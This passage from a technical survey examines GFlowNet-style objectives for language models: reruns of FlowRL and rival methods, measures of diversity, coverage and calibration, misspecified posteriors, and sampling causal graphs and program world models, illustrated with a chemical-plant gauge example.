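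*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) divides the squared loss by the length, instead of dividing the log-probabilities inside the square. This reduces the influence of long texts without changing the target, because a residual of zero still gives a loss of zero. The experiments used GFlowNets outside language modeling, and it remains unknown whether the change would keep gradients stable over thousands of tokens.

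### A rerun and some rival methods

Li and colleagues ran FlowRL as a baseline for their own method, DMPO, and found that it had no advantage in mathematics. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in the subject, FlowRL averaged 40.2 percent over six benchmarks, GRPO 42.5 and DMPO 44.5. They also tested visual versions of hard optimization problems, such as finding a short round trip, and scored solutions relative to those of a conventional solver. FlowRL got 38.9 percent, GRPO 38.4 and DMPO 43.1. This suggests that FlowRL's lead depends on the starting model or on how well GRPO is tuned. It does not refute the original results, because researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors.

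DMPO adds a second loss to GRPO. Within each group, this loss assigns each answer a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is a temperature. It then penalizes the squared difference between that target and the share implied by the model's per-token probabilities. On the visual problems, the matching loss alone scored 38.5 percent, within a tenth of a point of GRPO, and only combining the two improved the score.

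Other groups have improved diversity without a reward-proportional target. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty to GRPO that pushes correct answers toward equal probability. They argue that this target is robust because a model that spreads probability evenly across correct answers loses the least in the worst case if some solutions stop working. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the penalty raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 64 attempts by up to 10 points and kept single-attempt accuracy competitive.

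*ROAM-GRPO* (2026) changes GRPO in another way, with mixed results. On Omni-MATH, a difficult problem set, it solved 46.0 percent of problems with 16 attempts at each, compared with 41.3 percent for GRPO. On the hardest problems of the more familiar MATH set, it solved 89.8 percent, compared with 91.0 percent for GRPO.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built tasks on which a program both checks an answer and identifies which solution it is, so no judge is needed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three reinforcement learning objectives on five kinds of task, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 cases. On programming tasks, the model at first solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with one of the objectives as few as 22. Their remedy is to store one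 example of every distinct solution found in training and to practice all of them equally often. This raised both accuracy and diversity in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It requires no estimate of Z, and a solution that the model found only once gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times.

### Posterior sampling or a good regularizer?

Good regularization of reinforcement learning explains the gains of FlowRL and GFlowRL better than posterior sampling does. Neither paper compares how often a language model produces each solution with that solution's probability under the target distribution, so neither has direct evidence of posterior sampling. A higher average score isn't evidence of it either, because a model could score 100 percent by producing only one correct solution to each problem.

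The theory behind these losses also applies at zero loss, and training stays far from that point. In the FlowRL example with two correct answers out of eight, zero loss would require the average log-ratio per token to be 34.6 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. An answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.7 under the reference model can gain at most 0.36 per token, because no probability can exceed 1. Nearly all of the difference would have to come from making each token of a wrong answer about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Training stops long before that, so its results depend on the direction of the updates, which are GRPO's updates plus a pull toward the reference model.

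The experiments with β fit this reading. In FlowRL, accuracy rose from 31.3 percent at a β of 5 to 35.6 percent at 15, then fell to 35.1 percent at 30, as one would expect from tuning the strength of a penalty. In GFlowRL, shorter runs with β between 1 and 10 all scored between 37.2 and 38.2 percent. If β controlled how strongly the evidence counted, a tenfold change should have had a clearer effect.

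A KL penalty that pulls a model toward the reference model can preserve diversity without a GFlowNet objective. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept declining during training without the penalty. With a capable starting model, the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. Liu and colleagues list a weight of zero for GRPO's KL penalty, so they are comparing a method that has a pull toward the reference model with one that lacks it.

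A KL penalty doesn't always preserve variety, however, and its form and strength can matter as much as its presence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model built to answer database questions in five recognizable styles and then trained with GRPO. With the usual reverse KL penalty, most of its answers ended up in a single style, while a forward KL penalty preserved much more of the variety.

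Separating the two explanations would require running GRPO with the same per-token penalty, clip, group size and test settings as GFlowRL. If GRPO then matched GFlowRL, the regularizer would be the cause of the original gap. If GFlowRL still did better on problems with a known list of solutions, and produced those solutions in the proportions its target specifies, that would be evidence for posterior sampling.

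## Testing whether a sampler covers its target and is calibrated

Any model trained to sample from a posterior can be tested separately for whether its samples are varied, whether each output appears as often as the posterior specifies, and whether the resulting probabilities match what happens in the world. Researchers often measure only variety and then draw conclusions about the other two.

Suppose the chemical plant eventually learns from its records that 30 percent of high readings like the one in the gauge example came from a faulty gauge, 10 percent from a stuck valve and 60 percent from a runaway reaction. In that case, the prior and likelihood behind the posterior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 were badly wrong. The table compares three samplers. "Distance" is total variation distance, the share of samples that would have to move to another explanation for two distributions to match.

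| Sampler | Gauge, valve, reaction | Chance that two samples differ | Distance from the posterior | Distance from the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Exact posterior | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Matches the records | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0 |

Equal shares give the most variety but match neither the records nor the exact posterior. The sampler that matches the records is as varied as the exact posterior, so this measure of variety cannot distinguish them.

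### Measures of variety

In their sentence-continuation experiment, Hu and colleagues used a pretrained encoder to turn eight sentences into vectors, then averaged the cosine distance over all pairs. This works on any text, but it can give a higher score to a sampler that finds fewer explanations. For example, if "faulty gauge" and "runaway reaction" are 0.8 apart and a sampler produces each of them four times, 16 of the 28 pairs differ and the average is 0.46. A sampler that produces eight different explanations, each 0.4 from the others, averages only 0.4. Irrelevant text also raises the average, because the encoder has no information about which explanations fit the evidence.

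A language model judge can ignore differences in wording, but the gap between the GRPO scores reported by Liu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues suggests that its scores depend heavily on the setup. A judge that reads 16 answers also can't tell whether the sampler has lost a method that should appear 1 percent of the time, since even a perfect sampler would leave it out of 85 percent of such batches. Counting distinct solutions with a program, as d'Aliberti and colleagues did, avoids the need for a judge but doesn't measure the proportions in which they appear.

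Outside language modeling, GFlowNet researchers often evaluate a sampler by counting the high-reward objects it finds or by comparing average rewards. One common accuracy score is the average reward of the model's samples divided by that of a perfect sampler, capped at 100 percent. A collapsed model that always answers "faulty gauge" has a higher average reward than a perfect sampler, so it scores 100 percent.

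da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, found the same problem in trained networks. They took two GFlowNet variants and removed the constraint that the flow into each finished object must equal its reward, which provably lets them converge to a wrong distribution. The flawed variants got 100 percent on every task they attempted. Ordinary trajectory balance, which learned the target accurately, got 93.7 percent on sets, 81.4 on multisets and 97.0 on DNA sequences. The flawed variants also found more high-reward objects during training.

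### Checking the proportions

If researchers can list every output, they can compare the sampler's frequencies with the target directly, as they have for random integers, expressions equal to 24, small causal graphs and the artificial target with three peaks. This test has a noise floor because even a perfect sampler's frequencies fluctuate. With N draws from K equally likely outputs, the expected KL divergence of those frequencies from uniform is about (K − 1)/(2N). For 101 integers and the 512,000 draws that Hu and colleagues plotted, this is 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. They reported 9.75 × 10⁻⁵, so if they computed the figure from those draws, their model was as close to uniform as the test could measure. But a hundred integers are easy to find, so this success is weak evidence about long texts, where a sampler may never find most of the modes.

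da Silva and colleagues propose a test for targets too large to list, called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). It takes a small random set of outputs, rescales the model's probabilities to sum to 1 within the set, does the same with the rewards, and measures the distance between the two. Z cancels in the rescaling. FCS is the average distance over many sets. If every possible set has some chance of being drawn, the average is zero only when the model samples in proportion to reward.

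The model in the example answers "faulty gauge" 80 percent of the time, "stuck valve" 15 percent and "runaway reaction" 5 percent. For the gauge and the valve, the rescaled probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16 and the rescaled rewards are 0.67 and 0.33, so the distance is 0.18. The distance is 0.08 for the gauge and the reaction, and 0 for the valve and the reaction because the model has their ratio right. The average is 0.09, while the true distance over all three answers is 0.2. FCS therefore rises and falls with the true distance but does not estimate its value. In experiments, its rank correlation with the true distance was 0.99 on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and FCS took up to a thousand times less computation.

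FCS would be easy to apply to a language model, which gives the exact probability of any text in a single pass, although da Silva and colleagues did not try it. The difficulty is that their implementation builds the sets from objects sampled from a fixed policy. If that policy never produces a mode, FCS can't detect that the model has lost it, and a model that always answers "faulty gauge" would look perfect on its own samples. GFlowNets are prone to such gaps. *Avoid What You Know*, a 2026 study of exploration, shows a sampler trained on a target made of rings that keeps drawing from a region it already fits while misrepresenting others. The guarantee that a low FCS implies a small true distance is also of little use for text, because the bound multiplies the worst error on any set by the number of possible outputs.

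### Errors that more training does not fix

The damage from a training error depends on where it occurs. In the pipe network of the gauge example, the first choice is between "equipment" and "reaction", and the correct total flow is 0.01. If an extra 0.005 enters at the start and all of it goes to "reaction", the sampler ends up 0.30 from its target. If it goes to "equipment" instead, the distance can be as low as 0.03, because that branch should get 90 percent of the flow. da Silva and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for any network of choices. Some GFlowNet losses measure the average error over all steps, which is the same in both cases.

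They also prove that some networks can't represent their target. A graph neural network, the usual choice for building molecules and other graphs, describes each node by collecting information from its neighbors. If every node has the same number of neighbors and no other distinguishing features, all the descriptions are the same. The network must then give equal probability to every edge it could add, even when the resulting graphs have different rewards.

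The team built example graphs with eight nodes, each with three neighbors, where one new edge should have a probability of 0.1 and another 0.9. The network gave both edges the same probability, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. When the network also received the graph that each edge would produce, it learned the right proportions. For graphs without loops, ordinary graph networks can represent any distribution.

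This limit doesn't apply to language models, which process tokens in order and can distinguish any two unfinished texts. But most of the 2023 experiments trained only a small set of added weights, which could impose other limits.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

A method from statistics can measure KL divergence in both directions on real text. Let q be the sampler, p the target and w(y) = R(y)/q(y) the weight of a text. Then

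KL(q‖p) = log Z − E_q[log w]

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log w] − log Z

Only the forward KL requires texts from the target. The table shows why both matter. It compares the 80/15/5 model with one that assigns a probability of two thirds to the gauge, one third to the valve and 0.0001 to the runaway reaction. The true log Z is −4.61.

| Model | Average log w, own samples | Average log w, target samples | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
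|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/15/5 | −4.70 | −4.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Reaction almost missing | −4.71 | −4.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Judged by reverse KL, the two models are about equally good. Forward KL reveals that one of them has almost lost the dangerous explanation.

For text, log Z is unknown, but *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound it. The log of the average weight of K samples from q is, on average, at most log Z. If one of the K samples is replaced with an exact sample from the target, the result is, on average, at least log Z. The two bounds converge as K grows.

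The lower bound alone can be misleading. If the sampler almost never produces the runaway reaction, a batch of 1,000 samples contains none nine times out of ten. Every weight is then about 0.009 and the estimate of log Z is −4.71. Because the weights all agree, nothing looks wrong. An exact sample from the target has a one in ten chance of being a runaway reaction, and its weight of 10 would reveal the problem.

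Exact samples from the target are hard to obtain. Rejection sampling can supply them, but it could take hundreds of thousands of attempts for stories that a classifier rated at least 99 percent likely to be toxic. For a posterior, a tester can instead have the model write 25 tokens, then treat the last 10 as the evidence and hide the first 15. The hidden tokens are an exact posterior sample given the last 10, because the model generated both together. This method only works for evidence the model generated itself, not for outside evidence such as a real gauge reading, so a sampler could pass the test and still do badly on evidence the model would rarely generate.

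### How fine-tuned samplers compared

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to compare their own method with two kinds of fine-tuning. Their method addresses the problem that sequential Monte Carlo needs useful scores for unfinished texts. It trains a "twist" function to estimate how well the possible completions of a text will score on average, and then uses this estimate to choose the next token. PPO with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, while distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes forward KL. The base models were small: a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and GPT-2 Medium. The table gives reverse KL followed by forward KL:

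| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in missing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL and the highest forward KL of the three, as expected from a sampler that drops modes. It would have ranked first on reverse KL alone. On reviews, PPO's results varied too much between runs to support a firm ranking.

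The largest differences were in filling in missing text. DPG's forward KL of 4.9 means a typical exact sample is about 130 times less probable under DPG than under the target. For PPO, the factor is more than a million. DPG learned from exact samples, made with the 25-token trick, while PPO learned only from its own samples. The gap supports earlier evidence that the source of the training texts matters a great deal, although the two methods also minimize different divergences.

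The comparison does not include a GFlowNet, though it could, since the bounds only require a sampler whose probabilities can be computed. The story task of Hu and colleagues would suit the test well. One could measure coverage of the posterior directly by having the base model write whole stories, hiding the fourth sentence of each, and computing the probability the trained sampler assigns to it.

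### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions. The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower values are better for both.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of bins and doesn't reliably reward reporting the true probability. For example, if half of a set of statements are true, a forecaster who always answers 50 percent has a perfect ECE of 0. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to every true statement and 20 percent to every false one is far more useful but has a worse ECE of 0.15. The second forecaster does have the better Brier score, 0.025 compared with 0.25 (lower is better). The Brier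 score also splits into parts that separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell true statements from false ones.

One could test a posterior sampler by drawing many answers to each question, treating each answer's frequency as its probability, and comparing these probabilities with the truth. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an ECE or Brier score for a language model tuned with a GFlowNet loss. *GFlowPO* lists uses of GFlowNets in language-model training, including infilling, reasoning, faster training, safety testing and prompts for image models, but it lists no study of calibration.

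The closest evidence is mixed. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 12 models to sample from known mathematical distributions also improved their sampling from unfamiliar ones, including in ordinary language, but sometimes made their arithmetic worse. However, the paper uses "calibration" to mean following a specified distribution, so its results are about matching a target.

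*When the Next Step Is Not One Step* (2026) trained models to predict what a program with several concurrent processes would do next. Training on the full distribution of outcomes gave an ECE of 0.197 and a Brier score of 0.808, both worse than the 0.140 and 0.774 from ordinary training on single outcomes. With only one model per objective and 162 test prompts, this is weak evidence, but it shows that distribution matching does not guarantee calibration.

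Internal consistency does not establish calibration. A Bayesian's belief should not change in a predictable direction as new observations arrive. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes training that enforces this property, but stronger enforcement did not steadily improve calibration.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A more direct approach is to train a model to state its confidence and score the statement against the truth. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q. The reward is

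a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being correct. Claiming certainty earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, and claiming 50 percent earns 0.35. The honest 60 percent earns 0.36, the most possible. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

When the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Some proper scoring rules don't create this incentive. The logarithmic score penalizes a confident mistake without limit, and under it an answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct, given with 60 percent confidence, earns −0.07 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model would learn to prefer the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues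 prove that suitably bounded rules avoid this problem.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions whose supporting documents were sometimes missing, then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy | Brier | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | Brier, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
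| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. The model trained with the Brier term still had a large ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. On those questions, it also gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1, whereas a sampler's frequencies for such answers can't total more than 1.

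*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) further supports training on proper scores. Without such training, even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50 percent. The trained models beat that forecast in every field. Their calibration carried over to new fields, but their ability to tell true claims from false ones did not. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues, however, that a Brier reward works poorly for long answers with many claims, because differences in reward then depend mainly on which claims each answer happens to contain.

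In the gauge example, a model trained this way on the plant's records would learn to answer "runaway reaction, 60 percent". Because its reward comes from real outcomes, the model can correct a bad prior, which a posterior sampler cannot do. But the reward favors a single answer, so training would not encourage the model to mention the stuck valve. Proper scoring can therefore train a model to assign probabilities to the alternatives that a sampler generates.

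### When the posterior is wrong

Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose a safety valve opens in half its tests, but the model considers only two hypotheses, that it opens 40 percent or 70 percent of the time, and gives them equal priors. The posterior probability of the 40 percent hypothesis is 79 percent after 10 openings in 20 tests and 99.9 percent after 50 openings in 100 tests. The posterior correctly favors the hypothesis closer to the true rate, but more data only raises the probability of a false hypothesis. After the 100 tests, a perfect sampler will return that hypothesis almost every time.

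One response is to widen the hypothesis space. If the model also includes 50 percent and gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the same 100 tests raise the true hypothesis to a posterior probability of 88 percent. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1 percent, they raise it to 13 percent. For language models, the prior is the harder problem, since they can already write almost any explanation but may assign the true one a very low prior. A wider space also gives the sampler more modes to find, and each one it misses reduces the benefit.

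When the reward is a learned model, a related approach estimates how the sampler would change if the reward were different. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) describes a fast way to approximate this. Evaluating 10,000 versions of a small arithmetic sampler with this method took 0.049 seconds. The method covers only the kinds of error included in the uncertainty about the reward.

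Tempering makes the posterior less certain without adding hypotheses. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 treats 100 valve tests as if they were 10, and the posterior probability of the 40 percent hypothesis falls from 99.9 to 66 percent. But tempering also discounts good evidence. In the original gauge example, the reading was the only reason to suspect a runaway reaction, so the same tempering lowers the probability of one from 10 percent to 1.7 percent. An adviser that shuts the plant down when this probability reaches 5 percent would now keep it running.

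Flattening the whole posterior, including the prior, instead makes rare explanations more probable. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling raises the probability of the runaway reaction from 10 to 19 percent. With text, however, flattening also raises the probability of the enormous number of strings that are improbable because they are nonsense. Chen and colleagues warn that flattening a raw base model can make its output incoherent, and they use it only on models whose earlier training had narrowed their distributions.

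## Sampling candidate world models: causal graphs and programs

A world model describes how a whole system works, including what would happen if someone intervened in it, whereas an explanation such as "stuck valve" accounts for one gauge reading. A world model can be a causal graph or a program. GFlowNets can sample causal graphs from a posterior very accurately with five variables, but less reliably on larger problems. No one appears to have trained a language model with a GFlowNet loss to sample programs from a posterior over world models.

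### Several graphs for the same data

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose the chemical plant records the position of a valve, the pressure and the gauge reading. All three are correlated, but among occasions with the same pressure, the valve's position is unrelated to the gauge reading. Three graphs predict this pattern:

| Graph | Does moving the valve change the pressure? | Does resetting the gauge change the pressure? |
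|---|---|---|
| valve → pressure → gauge | Yes | No |
| valve ← pressure → gauge | No | No |
| valve ← pressure ← gauge | No | Yes |

The third graph would be right if an automatic controller set the pressure according to the gauge. Graphs like these are called Markov equivalent, and *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) explains that we can't tell them apart by passive observation. Tristan Deleu's doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks*, warns that choosing one of them arbitrarily can lead to unsafe decisions.

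### Building a graph edge by edge

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to sample graphs from their posterior. It starts each graph with no arrows and at each step either adds one or stops. The arrows must not form a cycle, so a mask blocks any arrow that would close one. The program updates the mask using a record of which variables lead to which others. If the valve already leads to the gauge, for example, the mask blocks an arrow from the gauge to the valve. Updating this record takes about d² operations for d variables, far fewer than searching the graph for cycles at every step.

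The reward is the prior probability of the graph times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all possible arrow strengths. This average has an exact formula only for simple families of models, such as linear relationships with Gaussian noise. For these families, the logarithm of the reward is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes. Adding an arrow into "pressure" therefore changes only the pressure term.

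Suppose that adding an arrow turns graph G into graph G′, which has k arrows. The training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of

P(add the arrow | G) × P(stop | G′) / P(stop | G) = (1/k) × R(G′) / R(G).

This is the condition that applied to "She ate" and "She ate a mouse", with an extra factor of 1/k because any of the k arrows could have come last. Every unfinished graph is also a valid graph with its own reward, so the sampler gets feedback on each arrow it adds.

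The sampler is a small transformer trained from scratch, not a language model. Once trained, it can draw any number of independent graphs with little compute, but its only input is the unfinished graph, so each new dataset requires a new training run. *DCD-PFN* (2026) describes a network that is amortized across datasets because it trains on many synthetic datasets and takes the data as an input. However, that network predicts only which variables are directly relevant to a chosen one, and it does not use a GFlowNet.

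### Comparison with the exact posterior

Five variables allow 29,281 possible graphs, so Deleu and colleagues could compute the exact posterior by scoring them all. They generated 100 observations from each of 20 random networks and compared the probability of every possible arrow under the sampler and under the exact posterior. These probabilities agreed closely, as did those of longer causal paths. Whitammer and colleagues used the same kind of test to measure the very small divergence they reported for off-policy trajectory balance.

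Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, extended the sampler to draw the strengths of the relationships as well. It first builds the graph, then samples the parameters for it. The reward now needs only the likelihood for one particular set of parameters, so there is no average to compute and the relationships can be neural networks. On 20 five-variable problems with linear relationships, the methods compared with the exact posterior as follows:

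| Method | Correlation with exact arrow probabilities | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet for graphs and parameters | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| BCD Nets, a variational method | 0.819 | 0.215 |
| GFlowNet for graphs, variational method for parameters | 0.816 | 0.237 |
| DiBS, another variational method | 0.737 | 0.312 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 0.067 | 0.357 |

This is the strongest evidence that a GFlowNet can sample whole hypotheses in the right proportions. The Metropolis–Hastings result is weak evidence about MCMC in general. A long enough chain would converge for a problem this small, so the near-zero correlation suggests that this one had barely started to mix.

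### Larger graphs and real data

With 20 variables there are about 10^72 graphs, too many to list. Deleu and colleagues therefore compared the sampled graphs with the one that generated the data, and found the 2022 sampler competitive with MCMC and variational methods. With 50 variables it was still competitive, but its results varied more, which they attribute partly to the network not fitting its target well. This test measures posterior sampling imperfectly. After only 100 observations, the exact posterior may spread over many graphs, so a method that happened to concentrate near the true graph would score better than a perfect sampler. Some of the methods that came closest to the true graph did so by including very few arrows.

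On real data, the posterior itself can be a poor guide to the causal graph. Deleu and colleagues used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, along with a reference graph of 17 arrows from earlier research. Turning a sampled graph into the reference graph took 22.9 changes on average, whereas a graph with no arrows would need only 17. The sampler ranked true arrows above false ones 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 48 to 55 percent for the six other methods. They caution that the reference graph may be incomplete.

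The GFlowNet's samples covered a range of hypotheses. They included graphs from several Markov equivalence classes, and several graphs from some of those classes, while 1,000 samples from BCD Nets contained only two different graphs.

Experiments that disturb the system carry more information. On 5,400 measurements that included cells treated with chemicals, the exact posterior ranked arrows correctly 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent for the GFlowNet meant to match it and 66.5 percent for an MCMC method.

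The size of the dataset probably explains part of this gap. With many observations, a single arrow can change the reward by an enormous factor, and the network has to learn these extreme ratios. Scaling them down would make training easier but would replace the posterior with a tempered one. The 2023 sampler had similar trouble with a dataset of 4,200 protein measurements. In a correct sampler, the log-probabilities of graphs rise in step with their log-rewards. Those of the 2023 sampler nearly did on a random 100 of the measurements, but not on all 4,200. A sampler is still needed with more data, because passive observations can't distinguish between Markov-equivalent graphs, however many there are.

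The 2023 sampler could still be useful at a larger scale. On data from 61 genes, it predicted unseen measurements much better than two MCMC methods did, with a negative log-likelihood of 265,000 compared with more than a million for each of them. On the protein data, it did slightly worse than the better MCMC method.

Recent work has focused on widening what these samplers explore and can represent. In *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026) report that a single GFlowNet often fails even on simple targets with several modes. They divide the possible outputs into groups, such as graphs with few, some or many arrows, and train a single network to sample from whichever group is requested. On a line of 256 positions with a peak near each end, an ordinary GFlowNet needed more than three times as many training steps to do as well as this method. The method also sped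 up training on graphs that allow for unrecorded common causes, but the team notes that samples can be checked against the true distribution only when these graphs are tiny.

da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026), in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, address the limit on graph neural networks that give equal probability to arrows they can't distinguish. Their sampler also receives information about when each node gained its connections, and this lets it learn targets that the ordinary version can't represent. GFlowNets also have competitors here. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) fits a distribution over causal graphs with PPO.

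### World models written as programs

A causal graph relates a fixed list of variables, while a program can also express rules such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies", which apply to any number of players and skulls. WorldCoder, a 2024 system, has a language model write a Python program that predicts the next state of an environment and the reward for each action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finished program runs without further calls to the language model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds that WorldCoder learns from little data and can adapt to a new environment by editing its code. A program also gives exactly reproducible predictions and can be formally verified, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026).

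WorldCoder tests its program against the transitions it has observed and has the language model fix the mistakes. GIF-MCTS, from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), explores a tree of possible edits instead. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes GIF-MCTS's search as selecting the versions that best explain the recorded data. Both methods look for one good program, so neither estimates how probable the alternatives are.

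In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity. They tested the system on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, giving it the output of an object detector instead of raw pixels. Before the test, they gave it a demonstration of less than a minute and then let it play for at most 3,000 steps. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21, and any positive score in Montezuma's Revenge means the player collected a key.

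| Method | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World did best with little data, but it still lost heavily at Pong, and its plans in Montezuma's Revenge succeeded in only 5 of 9 tries. On 1,000 frames of random play in that game, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for WorldCoder. WorldCoder's program, which allowed the player to fly, had fewer than 100 lines, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000.

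PoE-World treats its small programs as parts of one world model rather than as competing hypotheses. It multiplies their predictions, each raised to a power that serves as its weight, and fits the weights by maximum likelihood. Suppose one program gives a 70 percent chance that the player moves left and a 30 percent chance that the player stands still, while another gives 70 percent to moving right and 30 percent to standing still. Multiplying the two and rescaling makes standing still certain, although each program gave it only a 30 percent chance. Averaging them as equally probable hypotheses would give 35 percent to left, 35 percent to right and 30 percent to standing still. Multiplication makes sense when each program describes a different part of the world, but it gives no measure of uncertainty about whether the combined model is right.

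### Weighting programs by Bayes' rule

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) treats programs as rival hypotheses. The task is to recover a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs. A language model writes a set of candidate programs from the first examples. A program's prior is the probability the model gives its code, and its likelihood is 1 if it reproduces every example and 0 otherwise.

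Many different programs compute the same function. Chan and Cotterell run every program on a fixed set of test inputs, group those that agree on all of them, and add up the weights in each group. They then request the correct output for the input that should reduce their uncertainty most, discard the programs that got it wrong, and repeat. If too few programs remain, the model writes more with all the examples in its prompt, and the new programs' weights include a correction for the changed prompt. When one group has more than half the total weight, the procedure stops and returns a program from it.

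The number of questions depends on the prior probability of the true function's group. If that prior is 1 in 1,000 and every answer provides at least 0.7 bits of information, the procedure stops after at most 13 questions. It returns a wrong function only if some group with a larger prior also fits every answer. Both guarantees assume exact posterior weights, which a limited set of sampled programs can only approximate.

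They tested the method on 1,114 functions, with 10 examples at the start and a limit of 30. The comparison is an agent that leaves the choice of questions and the decision to stop to the language model:

| Language model | Accuracy, agent | Accuracy, Bayesian weights | Examples used, agent | Examples used, Bayesian weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 12.5% | 17.6% | 27.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.2% | 27.3% | 26.9 | 22.8 |
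| Qwen2.5, 7B | 15.6% | 32.2% | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Ministral, 8B | 26.4% | 22.6% | 22.9 | 23.7 |

Bayesian weighting helped five of the six models, even though the agent could also check two candidate programs against the hidden function. But all six are small by the standards of late 2026, and the best result is still below 50 percent, partly because the models often fail to write any program that fits the examples and partly because the prior is badly calibrated. For every model, the group with the most prior weight contained the true function much less often than that weight implied, so the procedure often stopped early on a wrong answer. A GFlowNet trained on the same prior and likelihood would be overconfident too, because it would learn to sample from the same posterior.

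The procedure also drops the remaining hypotheses once one group passes 50 percent, but a bound on harm computed from many theories would need them all. Hypotheses can also be sentences, as in earlier work cited by Piriyakulkij and colleagues that used probabilistic reasoning to revise rules written in ordinary language.

### What stands in the way of sampling programs

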